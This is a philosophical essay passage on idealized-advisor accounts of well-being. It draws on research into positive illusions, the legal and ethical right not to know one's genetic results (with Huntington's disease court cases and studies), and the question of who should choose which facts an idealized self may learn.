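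Pessimism can also look like accuracy when the truth happens to be bad. *Depressive realism and clinical depression* found that depressed patients were consistently more negative than other people. When they seemed more accurate about having no control, it was largely because they had applied the wrong rule of thumb to worse information.

### The case for positive illusions

Shelley Taylor and Jonathon Brown made a broader case for useful errors in "Illusions and Well-Being" (1988). They argued that mentally healthy people typically see themselves too favourably, exaggerate their control over events and are too optimistic about their future. In their view, these "positive illusions" help people to be happy, care about others and work productively. They reasoned that someone who expects to succeed tries harder and for longer, and so succeeds more often. According to *Adaptive value of positive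 illusions*, a review of this research, people also have such illusions about those close to them.

Randall Colvin and Jack Block objected in 1994 that much of Taylor and Brown's evidence did not compare people's opinions of themselves with an independent measure of what they were like. A woman who says she is an unusually good driver may be right. The next year, with David Funder, they compared people's descriptions of themselves with descriptions by trained examiners or friends. Those who described themselves too favourably had poorer social skills and more psychological problems, both five years earlier and five years later.

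The largest review of the dispute, *Self-Enhancement and Psychological Adjustment* (Dufner, Gebauer and colleagues, 2018), combined 299 samples totaling 126,916 participants. Self-enhancement here means the tendency to maintain unrealistically positive views of oneself. People who did this more were more satisfied with their lives and less depressed, across ages, sexes and cultures. Self-enhancement also predicted later well-being, which is better evidence of a cause than a correlation at a single moment. Self-enhancers made a good impression on strangers but had no such advantage among people who knew them well. Those who exaggerated qualities such as competence struck others as more capable but less warm.

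How researchers measure self-enhancement can bias the results in either direction. If people rate both their talents and their happiness, those who tend to rate themselves highly will seem talented and happy, even if they are wrong about both. Using friends' ratings can create the opposite bias. Suppose a researcher measures a man's illusion about his leadership by subtracting a friend's rating of it from his own. A friend who likes him may rate both his leadership and his happiness generously, which makes his illusion look smaller and his happiness greater. Illusions will then seem to go with unhappiness.

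The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack thinks the first problem explains most of the apparent benefit. He points out on his blog, Replication Index, that the correlation in Dufner and colleagues' review falls to 0.12 when other people judge the person's well-being. He and Hyunji Kim collected ratings from 458 families, each made up of a student and both parents. A general tendency to rate oneself favourably did not significantly predict the well-being on which all three family members agreed.

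His list of earlier studies also includes some that support Taylor and Brown. One looked at 78 people who had lived through the civil war in Bosnia. Mental health experts judged that those who rated themselves more favourably than their peers rated them had fewer difficulties, a correlation of 0.27. So illusions may help more in a catastrophe than in ordinary university life.

### Thinking well of oneself without being wrong

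Having a high opinion of oneself is different from having too high an opinion. Suppose Clara and Dev both rate their reasoning ability at 8 out of 10, but Clara's true ability is 8 and Dev's is 5. Eva accurately rates hers at 5. If the benefit comes from overrating oneself, Dev should do better than Clara and Eva. If it comes from having a high opinion of oneself, accurate or not, Clara and Dev should do equally well, and better than Eva. If it comes from accuracy, Clara and Eva should do better than Dev.

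Humberg, Dufner and colleagues (2019), in *Is accurate, positive, or inflated self-perception most advantageous for psychological adjustment?*, compared these possibilities directly, using data on reasoning and vocabulary from 2,823 people in five studies. A high opinion of oneself, correct or not, was the best predictor of most measures of adjustment. They also found a few specific benefits of being wrong about oneself. The evidence generally counted against both the idea that accuracy itself helps and the popular view that a slight exaggeration is best.

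This is good news for Clara, because full information would not change her opinion of herself. It is less reassuring for Dev, who can keep his high opinion of himself only if he stays mistaken. But he might also think well of himself for something he is good at, such as being patient with his children. Full information would include such strengths, and many people overlook some of their own.

It is also unclear how much a high opinion of oneself contributes to doing well and how much it results from doing well. A promotion, for example, may both make a man feel better about himself and lead to a good year. Orth and Robins (2022) reviewed studies that followed people over time and accounted for how they were doing at the start. Self-esteem still had an effect, but it averaged about 0.10.

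Most of these measures concern happiness or popularity rather than persistence, and a person can be happy or popular without being persistent. A man who believes he already speaks excellent Spanish may be pleased with himself for years without studying. Dufner and colleagues list this among the reasons to expect self-enhancement to do harm, along with the danger that people will set goals they can't reach.

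### When an error helps someone act

In some cases, confidence improves a person's chances. William James gave the example of a mountain climber who can escape only by making a dangerous leap, and who is more likely to succeed if he believes he can. Suppose his chance of success is 40% plus half his confidence. If he thinks he has a 40% chance, he really has a 60% chance. If he notices this and raises his confidence to 60%, his chance rises to 70%. He can go on correcting himself until his confidence and his chance are both 80%.

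At that point his estimate is completely accurate, and he is far better off than when he began. Only the last part of the benefit requires a mistaken estimate. If he were certain he would succeed, his actual chance would be 90%, which is 10 percentage points lower than he believed.

Now suppose there is also a path down the mountain that gives him a 95% chance of survival. A climber who judges his chances accurately will take it. A climber who is certain he will make the leap sees no reason to take the path, so he will jump, with a 90% chance of survival. His certainty makes him better at leaping, but it also leads him to leap when the path is safer.

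People seem to adjust somewhat to this difference. Taylor and Peter Gollwitzer reported in 1995 that people who were still making a decision showed fewer positive illusions than people who were planning how to carry out one they had already made. The idealized self only has to decide what would be best, and the actual person then has to act on it.

### A truthful advisor can recommend hope

An ideal advisor does not have to carry out its own advice, so the restaurant owner's idealized self can know that she is a good cook but not the best in town, and that her restaurant has a 40% chance of lasting five years. If the attempt is worth making at those odds, given what she cares about, it will want her to sign the lease. It can also want her to stay hopeful and to avoid reading reviews in the first month. If the attempt isn't worth making, her illusion was about to cost her her savings, and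 an advisor that shared it would have encouraged her to go ahead.

Hope doesn't have to involve a false belief, since a person can hope for something she knows has a 40% chance of happening. If she would work hard only while believing she was the best cook in town, her advisor might want her to go on believing it. She could hardly follow advice to do so after hearing the reason for it, but her advisor can want her to keep the belief without anyone telling her.

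The hypothesis would be more threatening if the advisor needed illusions to want anything at all for the person it advises. Suppose a father is convinced that his daughter is the best violinist in her school orchestra, but his idealized self knows that she is eleventh out of fourteen. If his idealized self still wants him to go to her concerts, his love didn't depend on the error. If it loses interest in her, something has gone badly wrong, and on the constitutive reading, going to the concerts may no longer be good for him.

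The research gives little reason to expect such a collapse. Where accuracy does any harm, the harm is usually small, and most parents seem able to love children whose limits they know well. But the studies compare people who are slightly more or less accurate about a few things. None followed somebody who had learned every unflattering fact about himself and everyone he loved. Learning all of this might still destabilize an advisor, much as learning where its values came from might.

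### How much self-scrutiny does a good life need?

The philosopher Valerie Tiberius defends limits on self-scrutiny in *The Reflective Life* (2008). She asks how people should live, judged from their own point of view, given their limited time, attention and self-knowledge. In her account, a good life holds up to people's own reflection, but they also have to live it, and reflecting can get in the way. If a man giving a toast at his sister's wedding stopped to examine whether he mostly wanted people to admire his speech, he might discover something true, but he would spoil the toast.

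Tiberius therefore values the ability to move between reflecting on life and becoming absorbed in it. She recommends moderate self-awareness rather than as much as possible, partly because of the research on positive illusions. She also defends some optimism about human nature, because cynicism makes it harder to keep up the commitments to other people that most of us value.

These are good reasons for the man at the wedding, but they are weaker for his idealized self, who has unlimited time and doesn't have to give a toast. Tiberius could reply that the idealized self is the wrong standard. If the right standard is the reflection a sensible human being can manage, then a fact that only a superhuman advisor would discover need not count against someone's life.

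But people often want their lives to meet a higher standard than passing their own honest scrutiny. Suppose a teacher takes great satisfaction in believing that his pupils learn a lot from him. He reflects on his work as honestly as anyone could expect, but the pupils are being polite and learn almost nothing. He would probably say that he had wanted to teach them, not just to have good reason to think he had.

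### The cost a person can't see

Yudkowsky has argued that self-deception is an unusually dangerous bet. He accepts that many people have been better off with some false belief, but says it is hard to know beforehand which false beliefs will help, just as it is hard to know which lottery numbers will win. Someone who doesn't know the truth can't work out how much being wrong about it will harm her, and a single bad outcome can outweigh years of comfort. His example is a person who finds a lump and prays instead of going to a doctor.

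Suppose that believing her business is healthy raises the restaurant owner's utility by 1 unit each month, and that if it is failing, a month's delay in finding out lowers her utility by 50. Ignoring the accounts then raises her expected utility only if the chance that the business is failing is below 2%. She would have to look at the accounts to estimate that chance properly. Her pleasant belief will also make the chance seem low, so she will tend to conclude that she shouldn't look.

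The social results in Dufner and colleagues' review may involve a drawback of this kind. A self-enhancer notices that he feels good and that strangers like him, but he is less likely to notice that his colleagues find him cold. Replication Index describes two earlier studies in which group members rated how well adjusted the others were. Self-enhancement correlated with better ratings at first, at about 0.35, but the correlations later became slightly negative, at −0.11 and −0.22.

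Yudkowsky's argument does not rule out every illusion. People can sometimes learn from others' experience how much harm a mistake usually does, without finding out whether they are making it themselves. Someone else may also be able to watch for the danger. If the owner's sister reads the accounts every month and promises to speak up when the money runs low, the owner can stay cheerful at much less risk. Yudkowsky hesitates to endorse rules that hold in every possible situation, though he thinks the one against self-deception has tremendous force.

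An idealized self with full information is in the sister's position. It knows what is in the accounts, so it can compare the comfort of an illusion with the harm the illusion does. The argument against self-deception is therefore a reason to let this idealized advisor see everything, even when it would want the actual person to see less. If the accounts were hidden from both of them, nobody could tell when the harm had come to outweigh the comfort.

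## What does the right not to know one's genes show?

The restaurant owner's sister reads accounts that the owner would rather not see. Doctors are often in a similar position, and medicine has developed rules for it. Many countries recognize a right not to know, which lets patients tell their doctors not to pass on certain results. Most of the debate about this right concerns genes. Huntington's disease is the usual example because a blood test can show that a healthy twenty-year-old will almost certainly develop an incurable illness.

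### A test that few people take

Huntington's disease gradually destroys nerve cells in the brain, causing involuntary movements, personality changes and eventually dementia. Symptoms usually begin between the ages of 30 and 50, and most people die within about 20 years of the first ones. The disease occurs when a short stretch of DNA in a single gene repeats too many times. Everyone has two copies of this gene, one from each parent, and one faulty copy is enough to cause the disease. An affected parent nearly always has just one faulty copy and passes on one of the two at random, so each child has a 50% chance of inheriting the faulty one. Nearly everyone with 40 or more repeats becomes ill if they live long enough, but some people with 36 to 39 never do.

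Researchers identified the gene for Huntington's disease in 1993, and laboratories can now count its repeats directly. In surveys before testing began, most people at risk said they would want to know, but far fewer have asked. Using 22 years of British records, Baig and colleagues estimated in 2016 that about 17% of people at 50% risk had taken the test.

One reason is that patients have been able to do little with the result. Drugs can ease the movements but do not slow the disease. In September 2025 the company uniQure reported that an experimental gene therapy had slowed it by 75% over three years, based on 12 patients who received a high dose and a comparison group from outside the trial. Two months later the company said that the US regulator no longer considered such a comparison adequate as the main evidence for approval. If a treatment turns out to work best before symptoms appear,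 people who refuse the test will lose much more than they do now.

### What the law protects

Two international texts from 1997 recognize the right. Article 10(2) of the Council of Europe's *Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine*, known as the Oviedo Convention, entitles people to know any information collected about their health, but adds that "the wishes of individuals not to be so informed shall be observed". Article 5(c) of UNESCO's *Universal Declaration on the Human Genome and Human Rights* calls for respect for each person's right to decide whether to hear the results of a genetic examination. Only the convention is a treaty, and it binds the countries that ratify it.

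The convention also allows a country's law to restrict the right in exceptional cases, either in the patient's own interests or where necessary to protect other people. According to *The best interests of the child and the return of results*, the convention's explanatory report gives the examples of a patient who could take effective steps to prevent a disease and a third party whom the information could protect. The right is therefore strongest where the patient can do least with the information.

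Neither Germany nor the United Kingdom had signed the convention when their courts considered Huntington's disease. In the German case, a doctor told a woman, with her former husband's agreement, that he had the disease and that their children might have inherited it. Legal restrictions on testing minors stopped her from finding out whether they had. She became depressed and sued the doctor. She also said that her sixteen-year-old son had left school and come to think that any effort was pointless. A test later showed that he did not have the gene, but she said that even then his family had struggled to restore his hope.

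An appeal court sided with the mother, but in May 2014 the Federal Court of Justice ruled that she could not claim damages. It reasoned that any parent may have to face the news that a child may have a serious inherited illness. Hebecker and Lutzi write in *Anmerkung zu BGH, Urt. v. 20. 5. 2014*, a commentary on the ruling, that the court expressly recognized for the first time a right not to know one's own genetic make-up. This right did not help the mother, because the news was not about her genes, and the children had not sued. The court's remarks about the right were therefore not needed for its decision.

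In the English case, *ABC v St George's* (2020), a daughter complained that nobody had told her about her father's Huntington's disease. He had killed her mother in 2007, and a court had sent him to a psychiatric hospital, where doctors came to suspect that he had the disease. She became pregnant in July 2009. The doctors asked his permission to tell his daughters, but he refused because he thought the news might affect their decisions about having children. She gave birth in April 2010, and that August a doctor told her by mistake. She tested positive in 2013, and her child has a 50% chance of having inherited the gene. She said she would have ended the pregnancy if she had known.

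Mcmillan (2020), in *ABC v St George's Healthcare Trust and Ors*, explains that the judge found that only one of the three hospital trusts owed the daughter a duty of care. That trust had a close relationship with her because it had offered therapy to the family. It had to weigh her interest in knowing against her father's and the public's interest in medical confidentiality, but it did not have to tell her. The judge found that its doctors had weighed these interests properly, since responsible experts disagreed about what they should have done, and that the daughter had not proved she would have had a termination if told.

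NHS Resolution's *Case of note* reports that an ethics committee met in October 2010 to decide whether to tell the woman's sister, and a majority voted against it. By then the woman had known about their father for two months and had not told her sister either. A person can feel wronged at not being told such news and still hesitate to pass it on.

Both women lost. But in both cases somebody already had the information, and the dispute was about whether that person should share it. Neither woman argued that the doctors should not have known.

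### When doctors stopped insisting

Some people think the right makes less sense when, unlike with Huntington's, a result could save the patient's life. In March 2013 the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics, a professional body, took roughly this view. It recommended that laboratories sequencing a patient's genome for any reason also look for dangerous variants in 56 other genes and report what they found to the patient's doctor. These genes were linked mainly to cancers and heart conditions that doctors could prevent or treat, and the Huntington's gene was not among them. Under the recommendation, patients could decline the extra findings only by refusing sequencing altogether.

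Suppose a couple wanted to find out why their son had seizures. Under the 2013 policy, they might also learn that he had a high risk of bowel cancer as an adult, and that one of them probably shared that risk. They could avoid learning this only by giving up the test he needed. The College argued that a doctor's duty to prevent harm outweighed such concerns about choice. After a year of criticism it changed its position, and since April 2014 it has recommended letting patients opt out of the extra analysis beforehand. It kept the opt-out as the list grew to 84 genes in the 2025 version.

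The argument from usefulness also applies to fewer cases than it seems to. *Incidental findings of uncertain significance* discusses the claim that ignorance was reasonable for Huntington's but no longer makes sense now that broad testing can do so much good. It replies that this claim assumes, without showing, that something can be done about the finding. Broad testing also turns up variants whose effects nobody understands. A woman who learns that she has one may worry for years without knowing whether it puts her at risk, and with no way to reduce the risk if it does.

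### Does ignorance undermine autonomy?

Defenders of the right not to know usually appeal to autonomy, a person's ability to direct her own life. The philosophers John Harris, Kirsty Keywood and Rosamond Rhodes think this is a mistake. Harris and Keywood argue that someone who does not know she has five years to live instead of twenty-five cannot plan sensibly, because many of her priorities will be wrong. Rhodes argues that a person who chooses not to know is leaving her life to chance and cannot defend that choice by appealing to her right to direct her own life.

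Tuija Takala, who defended a right to "genetic ignorance", thinks people should judge for themselves whether the benefits of a test result outweigh the harm it could do them. Roberto Andorno similarly argues in *The right not to know* (2004) that a wish for ignorance can itself express a person's autonomy, and that giving her the result anyway takes the decision away from her. But he thinks the patient must choose ignorance explicitly, rather than have doctors presume she wants it, and that her choice can be overridden when withholding the result would expose someone else to serious harm.

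In *The Right Not to Know*, Davies and Savulescu (2020) bring the two sides closer by separating decisions about information from the practical decisions that would use it. A woman whose father has Huntington's may know exactly what the disease does, that her own risk is 50%, and what she gives up by not taking the test. Her decision to refuse it is then well informed, though it leaves her less informed when she later decides whether to buy a house with stairs. Rhodes's argument would rule out her refusal only if people had to be as autonomous as possible at all times, or if losing some autonomy meant losing all of it. Davies and Savulescu find both ideas implausible.

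They also consider John Stuart Mill's example of a traveller about to cross an unsafe bridge. Mill thought it acceptable to seize him if there was no time to warn him, because he does not want to fall into the river. Stopping him protects him from an uninformed choice, which seems to count against a right to ignorance, but the example works only because we can safely assume that he minds falling in more than being stopped. A woman who badly wants children may know that she could not bring herself to have them after a positive test, so nobody can safely assume that she would rather have the result.

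The traveller also has to hear about the bridge now or never, whereas someone who declines a genetic test this year can take it next year. Once they have heard the result, they cannot forget it. *Integrating Genetic Information into the Electronic Health Record* cites the European Society of Human Genetics on this inability to "undo" what a person has learned. So there is often a good reason to wait, but it no longer applies when a decision has a deadline, as one did in *ABC*.

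Bortolotti (2012) gives a different reply to Harris and Keywood in *The relative importance of undesirable truths*. She thinks the important part of autonomy here is authorship of one's own life, which means choosing goals that fit one's own beliefs, desires and values. In her example, a woman called Gina wants to be a mother but has a condition that makes her infertile. If Gina never finds out, her plan is less likely to succeed, but it is still her plan. In another version, Gina has no real wish for children and plans to have them because everyone around her expects it. Not knowing this about herself does more damage to her autonomy, because the plan doesn't reflect what she wants.

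Bortolotti groups the result of a Huntington's test with Gina's infertility. The result may change how a person's plans turn out, but people can plan rationally without knowing when they will die, and nearly everyone does. She contrasts this with learning about one's own biases, which can be just as unsettling but which she thinks people need to do in order to direct their own lives. She does not conclude that the wish for genetic ignorance should override everything else.

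This distinction limits how much the genetic case can support in an extrapolation. If the distinction is right, a person could refuse to hear about her genes and still be the author of her life, but she would have a weaker case for shielding herself from the fact that she took up a cause to impress a friend. Yet facts like that, about her motives, are the most likely to debunk her values. The right not to know is best suited to facts about a person's prospects. These mostly concern means and circumstances, and an idealized self can usually learn them without changing what it cares about.

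Harris and Keywood's argument also looks stronger when applied to an idealized self than to a patient. A patient has to live with her result, so she may have good reasons to choose hope over perfect planning. But her idealized self serves as her advisor, and it will give her worse advice if it doesn't know how long she has left.

### The asking does the telling

A patient can refuse a particular fact only if he knows there may be something to refuse. If a stranger asks the traveller whether he wants to hear about the safety of the bridge, the traveller will guess that it is unsafe. As Davies and Savulescu put it, "the asking does the telling". The same thing happens when a doctor tells a patient that something has come up in his results and asks whether he wants to know what it is. The patient then knows enough to worry but too little to decide, and Davies and Savulescu do not think that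 a refusal at this stage is even minimally informed.

The German court noticed the same difficulty. It said that a person can freely decide not to receive information only if they know the information exists, and it doubted that merely telling someone they might carry a hereditary disease would infringe their right. The appeal court had suggested involving a neutral third party, such as a child psychologist. Hebecker and Lutzi point out that the psychologist, like the doctor, would have to find out what the children wanted without revealing the news. Protecting the right absolutely would mean never saying anything, which they think could be appropriate for minors at most.

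The problem is much smaller if doctors ask patients before anyone knows their results. Suppose 10 in 1,000 patients at a clinic have a dangerous variant. If the doctor asks only those 10 whether they want to hear about it, they can infer that they have it. If she asks all 1,000 before the laboratory starts work, each patient learns only that people like him have a 1% chance of having it. The American opt-out works this way, and so would a public register where people could record their refusals in advance.

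Even this arrangement can fail if a relative takes the test. In another of Bortolotti's examples, Francis may have inherited Huntington's and does not want to know, but his son George wants to be tested. Suppose Francis has a 50% chance of having the gene, which gives George a 25% chance. If George tests positive, Francis must have it too. If George tests negative, Francis's chance falls to one in three, because a father without the gene is twice as likely to have a son without it as a father who has it. Francis will learn something from either result unless George can hide it, which will be hard if George comes home upset.

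The right does not oblige George to stay untested or to hide his feelings. Davies and Savulescu describe it as a right against specific people, such as doctors, and not against everyone. So it would not stop a father from telling his daughter about his own diagnosis, even though the news is also about her. Some philosophers think even this narrower claim is too strong. In *From a Right to a Preference*, Dive (2021) argues that a wish for genetic ignorance is better understood as a preference, which doctors should weigh with other considerations.

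### What happened to people who heard

Those who defend ignorance often expect bad news to devastate people. In 1992 Wiggins and colleagues published a Canadian study that followed 135 people at risk of Huntington's for a year. The gene was still unknown, so the tests used nearby genetic markers and could only raise or lower a person's estimated risk. People whose estimated risk fell became less distressed. People whose estimated risk rose were no more distressed at any follow-up than before the test, and their distress declined slightly over the year. The third group had learned nothing, either because the test was uninformative or because they had chosen not to take it. After a year they were more depressed than either of the other groups.

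This does not show that everyone would be better off knowing. The people who took the test had chosen to, received counselling, and probably expected to cope. Those who stayed away may have known that they would not. The group that learned nothing also included people who had wanted an answer and were disappointed, and they differ from people who were content never to ask.

Averages can also hide rare disasters. Almqvist and colleagues (1999) asked testing centres around the world what had happened to 4,527 people after they took the test. Of these, 44 people, or about 1%, had a crisis: five killed themselves, 21 attempted suicide and 18 went into hospital for psychiatric reasons. All five who died already had signs of the disease, so its effects on the brain may have contributed. But of the 13 people without symptoms who had a crisis in the first year, 11 had received bad news. The risk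 was higher for people who were unemployed or had a recent psychiatric history.

The results were milder for Alzheimer's disease, where one common gene variant raises a person's risk without making the disease certain. In the REVEAL trial, which Robert Green and colleagues published in 2009, 162 healthy adults who had a parent with the disease took a genetic test. The researchers randomly chose who would hear the result. Over the following year, those who heard it were no more anxious or depressed on average than those who did not. Among those who heard it, people with the variant were more distressed about the test than people without it. The researchers had excluded people who were already severely anxious or depressed, so the trial provides little evidence about the people most likely to suffer.

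Bad news can affect more than mood. In 2014 Lineweaver and colleagues compared older people with the same risky variant, some of whom knew they had it. Those who knew rated their memories as worse and did worse on a memory test. The researchers had not randomly assigned who learned their results, but Turnwald and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned what people were told. They tested people for variants linked to exercise capacity or to feeling full after a meal, then told them they had the risky or the protective version, regardless of their real genes. People who believed they had poor genes for exercise ran for less time on a treadmill, and their lungs exchanged gases less efficiently than before. People who believed they had protective genes for appetite felt fuller after the same meal and produced more of a hormone that signals fullness. Some of these effects were larger than those of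 the genes themselves.

Because half the results were random, the experiment shows the effect of believing a result, whether or not it is true. A true result could presumably have the same effect, so a woman who correctly learned that she had poor endurance might end up with even less. This is a direct reason for her not to hear the result, but it isn't a reason to keep it from her idealized self, who doesn't need physical endurance.

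Emily Oster, Ira Shoulson and Ray Dorsey (2013) asked why so few people take the Huntington's test when it is accurate and cheap. They found that untested people were too optimistic about their health and made plans, such as when to retire, as though they did not have the gene. People who knew they had it planned very differently, and someone who took a 50% risk seriously would presumably plan somewhere in between. Oster and colleagues concluded that people avoid the test partly to protect hopeful beliefs they enjoy, even though those beliefs distort their decisions.

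So people who don't know their genes don't always have an accurate sense of their uncertainty, and some may prefer it that way. A man who has spent twenty years planning for a retirement he won't live to reach may have been happier in that time than his better-informed brother.

### Knowing without telling

All of this supports respecting a real person's choice not to hear something, at least if she understands roughly what she is refusing and her ignorance does not endanger anyone else. It gives much less support to keeping the same fact from her idealized self. The laboratory may have her result on file for years without violating her right, as long as nobody passes it on. Letting her idealized self know the result is similar, if that knowledge isn't passed on either.

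But advice can reveal what it is based on. Some fertility clinics have faced this problem with patients at risk of Huntington's who want children without the gene but do not want to learn whether they have it. In non-disclosing testing, the clinic makes embryos, tests them, transfers only unaffected ones, and tells the patient nothing about the results. The clinic may find out that she has the gene. Or it may find strong evidence that she does not, and still have to repeat an expensive and unpleasant procedure she doesn't need, because she could infer the result if it stopped.

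The alternative is exclusion testing, in which the clinic never finds out whether the patient has the faulty gene. If the patient's father had the disease, the clinic discards every embryo that has inherited the relevant stretch of DNA from him, without checking whether that stretch contains the gene. About half of such patients do not have the gene, so all the embryos discarded for them would have been free of it. The clinic accepts this inaccuracy so that its behaviour cannot reveal whether the patient has the gene.

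Something similar could happen if a machine acted on people's extrapolated volitions. If it quietly began moving a man's retirement savings into a fund for nursing care, he would soon work out why. But his idealized self could take this into account, because it also knows how much he wants not to find out. It might want the machine to leave his savings alone, or to make the same modest arrangements for everyone at 50% risk. The risk of giving the result away is a reason to be careful about acting on the verdict, but it does not require keeping the result from the idealized self.

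The person may have a different objection. Suppose Francis, at forty, decides to train as a boatbuilder. His idealized self knows that he has the gene and that in eight years he will be unable to hold a chisel steady, so it wants him to travel instead. Nobody tells Francis any of this, but cheap tickets keep turning up and the apprenticeships always seem to be full. If he later discovered why, he could fairly complain that the test result had directed his life even though he had refused the test to prevent that.

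The legal right wouldn't cover Francis's complaint, since it only limits what his doctors may tell him. But Takala's and Andorno's reasons for the right seem to cover it. They wanted people to be able to decide what part such facts would play in their lives, and Francis had decided. On the evidential reading, his complaint does not show that the idealized self was wrong about what would be good for him, though it may be a good reason not to act on its advice. On the constitutive reading, what is good for him simply is what this informed self wants for him, so his objection to having it as his judge counts only if that self shares the objection or the theory gives him some say in who judges him.

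Even then, Francis can object only to kinds of information he has thought about. He watched Huntington's disease kill his mother, so he can refuse to have his life judged in light of a test for it. A fully informed idealized self would also learn countless facts of kinds that Francis has never imagined, and he has neither accepted nor refused those.

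## Who may choose what the idealized self learns?

Francis could at least name the test he refused. For everything he has never thought about, either someone else decides what his idealized self learns, or it learns everything. Letting it learn everything avoids the question of who decides, and there is an argument that nothing less will do:

1. The idealized self's verdict outranks the person's present opinion because the idealized self is free of the ignorance that makes the opinion doubtful.
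2. A filter leaves the idealized self ignorant of something.
3. So a filtered verdict has no more authority than the person's present opinion.

The conclusion is too strong. American courts often keep a defendant's earlier convictions from the jury because jurors might give them too much weight. After four days of testimony, the jurors still know far more about the case than somebody who has read one headline. Similarly, an idealized self that lacks a single fact still knows far more than the actual person, so the person has good reason to defer to it on every question the fact doesn't affect.

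But people want filters for facts that do affect the verdict, since irrelevant facts, such as the melting point of tin, don't need to be kept out. When a filter changes the answer to a question, it weakens the verdict's authority on that question, and the person can fairly ask who chose the filter.

The altruist, for example, wants his idealized self not to read the novel that would make him an egoist. A woman who has lived in a religious sect since she was nineteen wants hers not to hear any criticism of the sect. She has noticed that members who listen to critics usually leave and later say they are glad they did. She would hate to become one of them. Both follow the same rule of keeping out anything that would make them give up what they care about most. Many outsiders will sympathize with his filter and worry about hers, but that may be only because they share his values.

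### What entitles a theory to idealize?

The first step of the argument assumes that removing ignorance gives a verdict authority. Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, asks what entitles a theorist to assume this if the theory isn't meant to track an independent truth. This was the point of his comparison with charging a watch. Filters raise the same difficulty, because a theorist who denies any independent truth can't defend a filter by claiming that it makes the verdict more reliable.

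Sobel sets out the other defences that Enoch considers. One is that informed desires fit our judgements about what is good for people better than actual desires do. Enoch replies that philosophers could construct many theories that fit equally well, so fit alone is not enough reason to accept one. Another defence is that people already idealize in ordinary life. Someone unsure about a job offer, for instance, might imagine the work more fully before trusting her feelings about it. Enoch thinks people do this because they believe, rightly or wrongly, that there is an independent fact to discover. But Sobel points out that many leading defenders openly aim to revise the ordinary notion of value, which Enoch allows.

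Sobel's own defence is that only an informed desire is for the option as it really is. A woman who wants to marry her high school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible, wants a marriage she has imagined. Sobel also doubts that defenders idealize to get answers they already believe. It is very hard to know what a highly informed self would want, so anyone rigging a theory would have chosen one with more predictable results.

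Enoch replied to Sobel in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. The philosopher Dale Dorsey argues that both critics and defenders have overlooked how many different roles idealization can play in a theory of this kind.

If Sobel is right, the argument against filters needs a different first step. The idealized self's verdict has authority because it is based on the options as they really are, and ignorance weakens that authority only when it gives the self a false or incomplete picture of them. A filter that removed only distortions would therefore leave the verdict's authority intact. The altruist and the sect member would both say their own filter does this.

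### Can a neutral rule separate the two filters?

Sobel's purpose suggests a rule that takes no side between altruism and the sect: the idealized self must learn anything that corrects a factual belief on which one of the person's values rests. Suppose the sect member wants to live in a community whose founder cured a blind boy, and the sect's former treasurer has written an account showing that the boy could always see and that the founder paid his parents. Her idealized self must read the account, because the community she wants to belong to doesn't exist. The rule doesn't obviously require the altruist's idealized self to read the novel, which doesn't dispute that the people he helps are real and need his help. But it would require his idealized self to read a report that the wells he paid for are dry, so it isn't biased in his favour.

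This works until the sect member says she never cared about the miracle. She values obedience for its own sake, and the threat to her devotion is a true memoir by a woman who left, which describes at length the first morning she chose her own breakfast. Like the novel, the memoir gives a vivid sense of what a different life could be like, which on Sobel's account is a reason to include it. Both may also leave out a good deal. A rule based only on accuracy will treat them alike.

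Two other neutral rules also fail to separate the sect member from the altruist. A rule that allows only narrow filters would stop her from barring all criticism and let him bar one book, but if the memoir is the only thing that would change her mind, she can bar it alone. A rule against filters that somebody taught the person for the teacher's own advantage would exclude the one she learned from the sect's leaders. But it might also exclude the altruist's, since he may have learned to avoid selfish books from a charity that depends on people like him.

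Yudkowsky tests general principles of this kind by imagining terrorists who are programming a superintelligence and honestly fear making a mistake. He asks what advice he would give them, then follows it himself. The advice has to be general enough to help people escape errors they don't know they are making, and he has to accept that he may be making some too. He can't tell the terrorists to adopt his values, because they would never take that advice.

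By this test, if the altruist thinks the sect member should listen to her critics, he should read the novel. He could try advising her to avoid only influences that would persuade people whether or not they had merit, but two people can accept that neutral rule and disagree about which books it rules out. She would happily agree to it and avoid the memoirs of former members, because the sect's elders have always told her that those memoirs persuade people this way.

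So a neutral rule can expose a filter that protects a factual mistake, as the filters of most real sects probably do. It can't settle the case of the novel and the memoir. Either whoever designs the idealization, the actual person or the idealized self has to judge these influences directly.

### A designer, the person or the idealized self

A designer who admires altruism will be tempted to bar the novel, and one who grew up on the farm will be tempted to bar the memoir. Yudkowsky considers a designer who extrapolates people's compassion but leaves out their hatred. Few readers would object to the result, but he points out that the decision to keep compassion came from the designer's own judgement. Yudkowsky would rather extrapolate everyone's ability to make such judgements than build in one person's conclusions.

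Yudkowsky accepts that designers can't avoid influencing the outcome, since even handing the decision to humanity "is still a decision". But he objects to trying out different versions and keeping the one whose results the designer likes, which he calls gerrymandering. Suppose each reasonable-looking filter has a one in four chance of producing the answer a designer wants. With three attempts, the chance of getting that answer at least once is 1 − 0.75³, or about 58%. With sixteen, it is about 99%, and you can learn almost nothing from the answer except what the designer wanted. Yudkowsky would allow three attempts, but he says that a team whose first attempt fails must rethink its whole strategy before trying again. He calls a team that needs more than three incompetent.

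Letting the actual person choose makes one set of their opinions immune to correction, though it seems more respectful. *Why We Need to Idealize Ethics* (2006), a post on a philosophy weblog, objects to the simple relativist view that an act is wrong for someone just because they disapprove of it. On that view nobody could be mistaken about morality, so reflecting on it would be pointless. Idealizing was supposed to make such mistakes possible. But if the person's present opinion determines the filter, they can't be mistaken about the filter, and the sect member can't be wrong to bar the memoir.

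People can also be too strict about where reflection may lead. Yudkowsky imagines Americans of 1800 seeing the year 2000. Abolitionists might be glad that slavery had ended, but he thinks most of them would recoil from interracial marriage, and might then wonder whether abolition was a good idea if it led there. If they could have chosen what their idealized selves read based on where it led, they might have excluded some of the best arguments against slavery. Other people are too trusting. A curious man might agree to let his idealized self look at the spirals of pixels that override the brain.

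The person may not have a settled opinion about what his idealized self should learn. The altruist might want to protect the people who depend on him and also despise anyone who is afraid of a book. Telling him to use whichever filter he would choose under the best filter doesn't help. Carlsmith compares this to telling a group that can't agree on a voting procedure to use the best one. He also asks why a person's views about procedures should overrule everything else they care about. If a way of reflecting that the altruist approves of would make him stop caring about strangers, he could take that as a reason to give up the concern or to distrust that way of reflecting.

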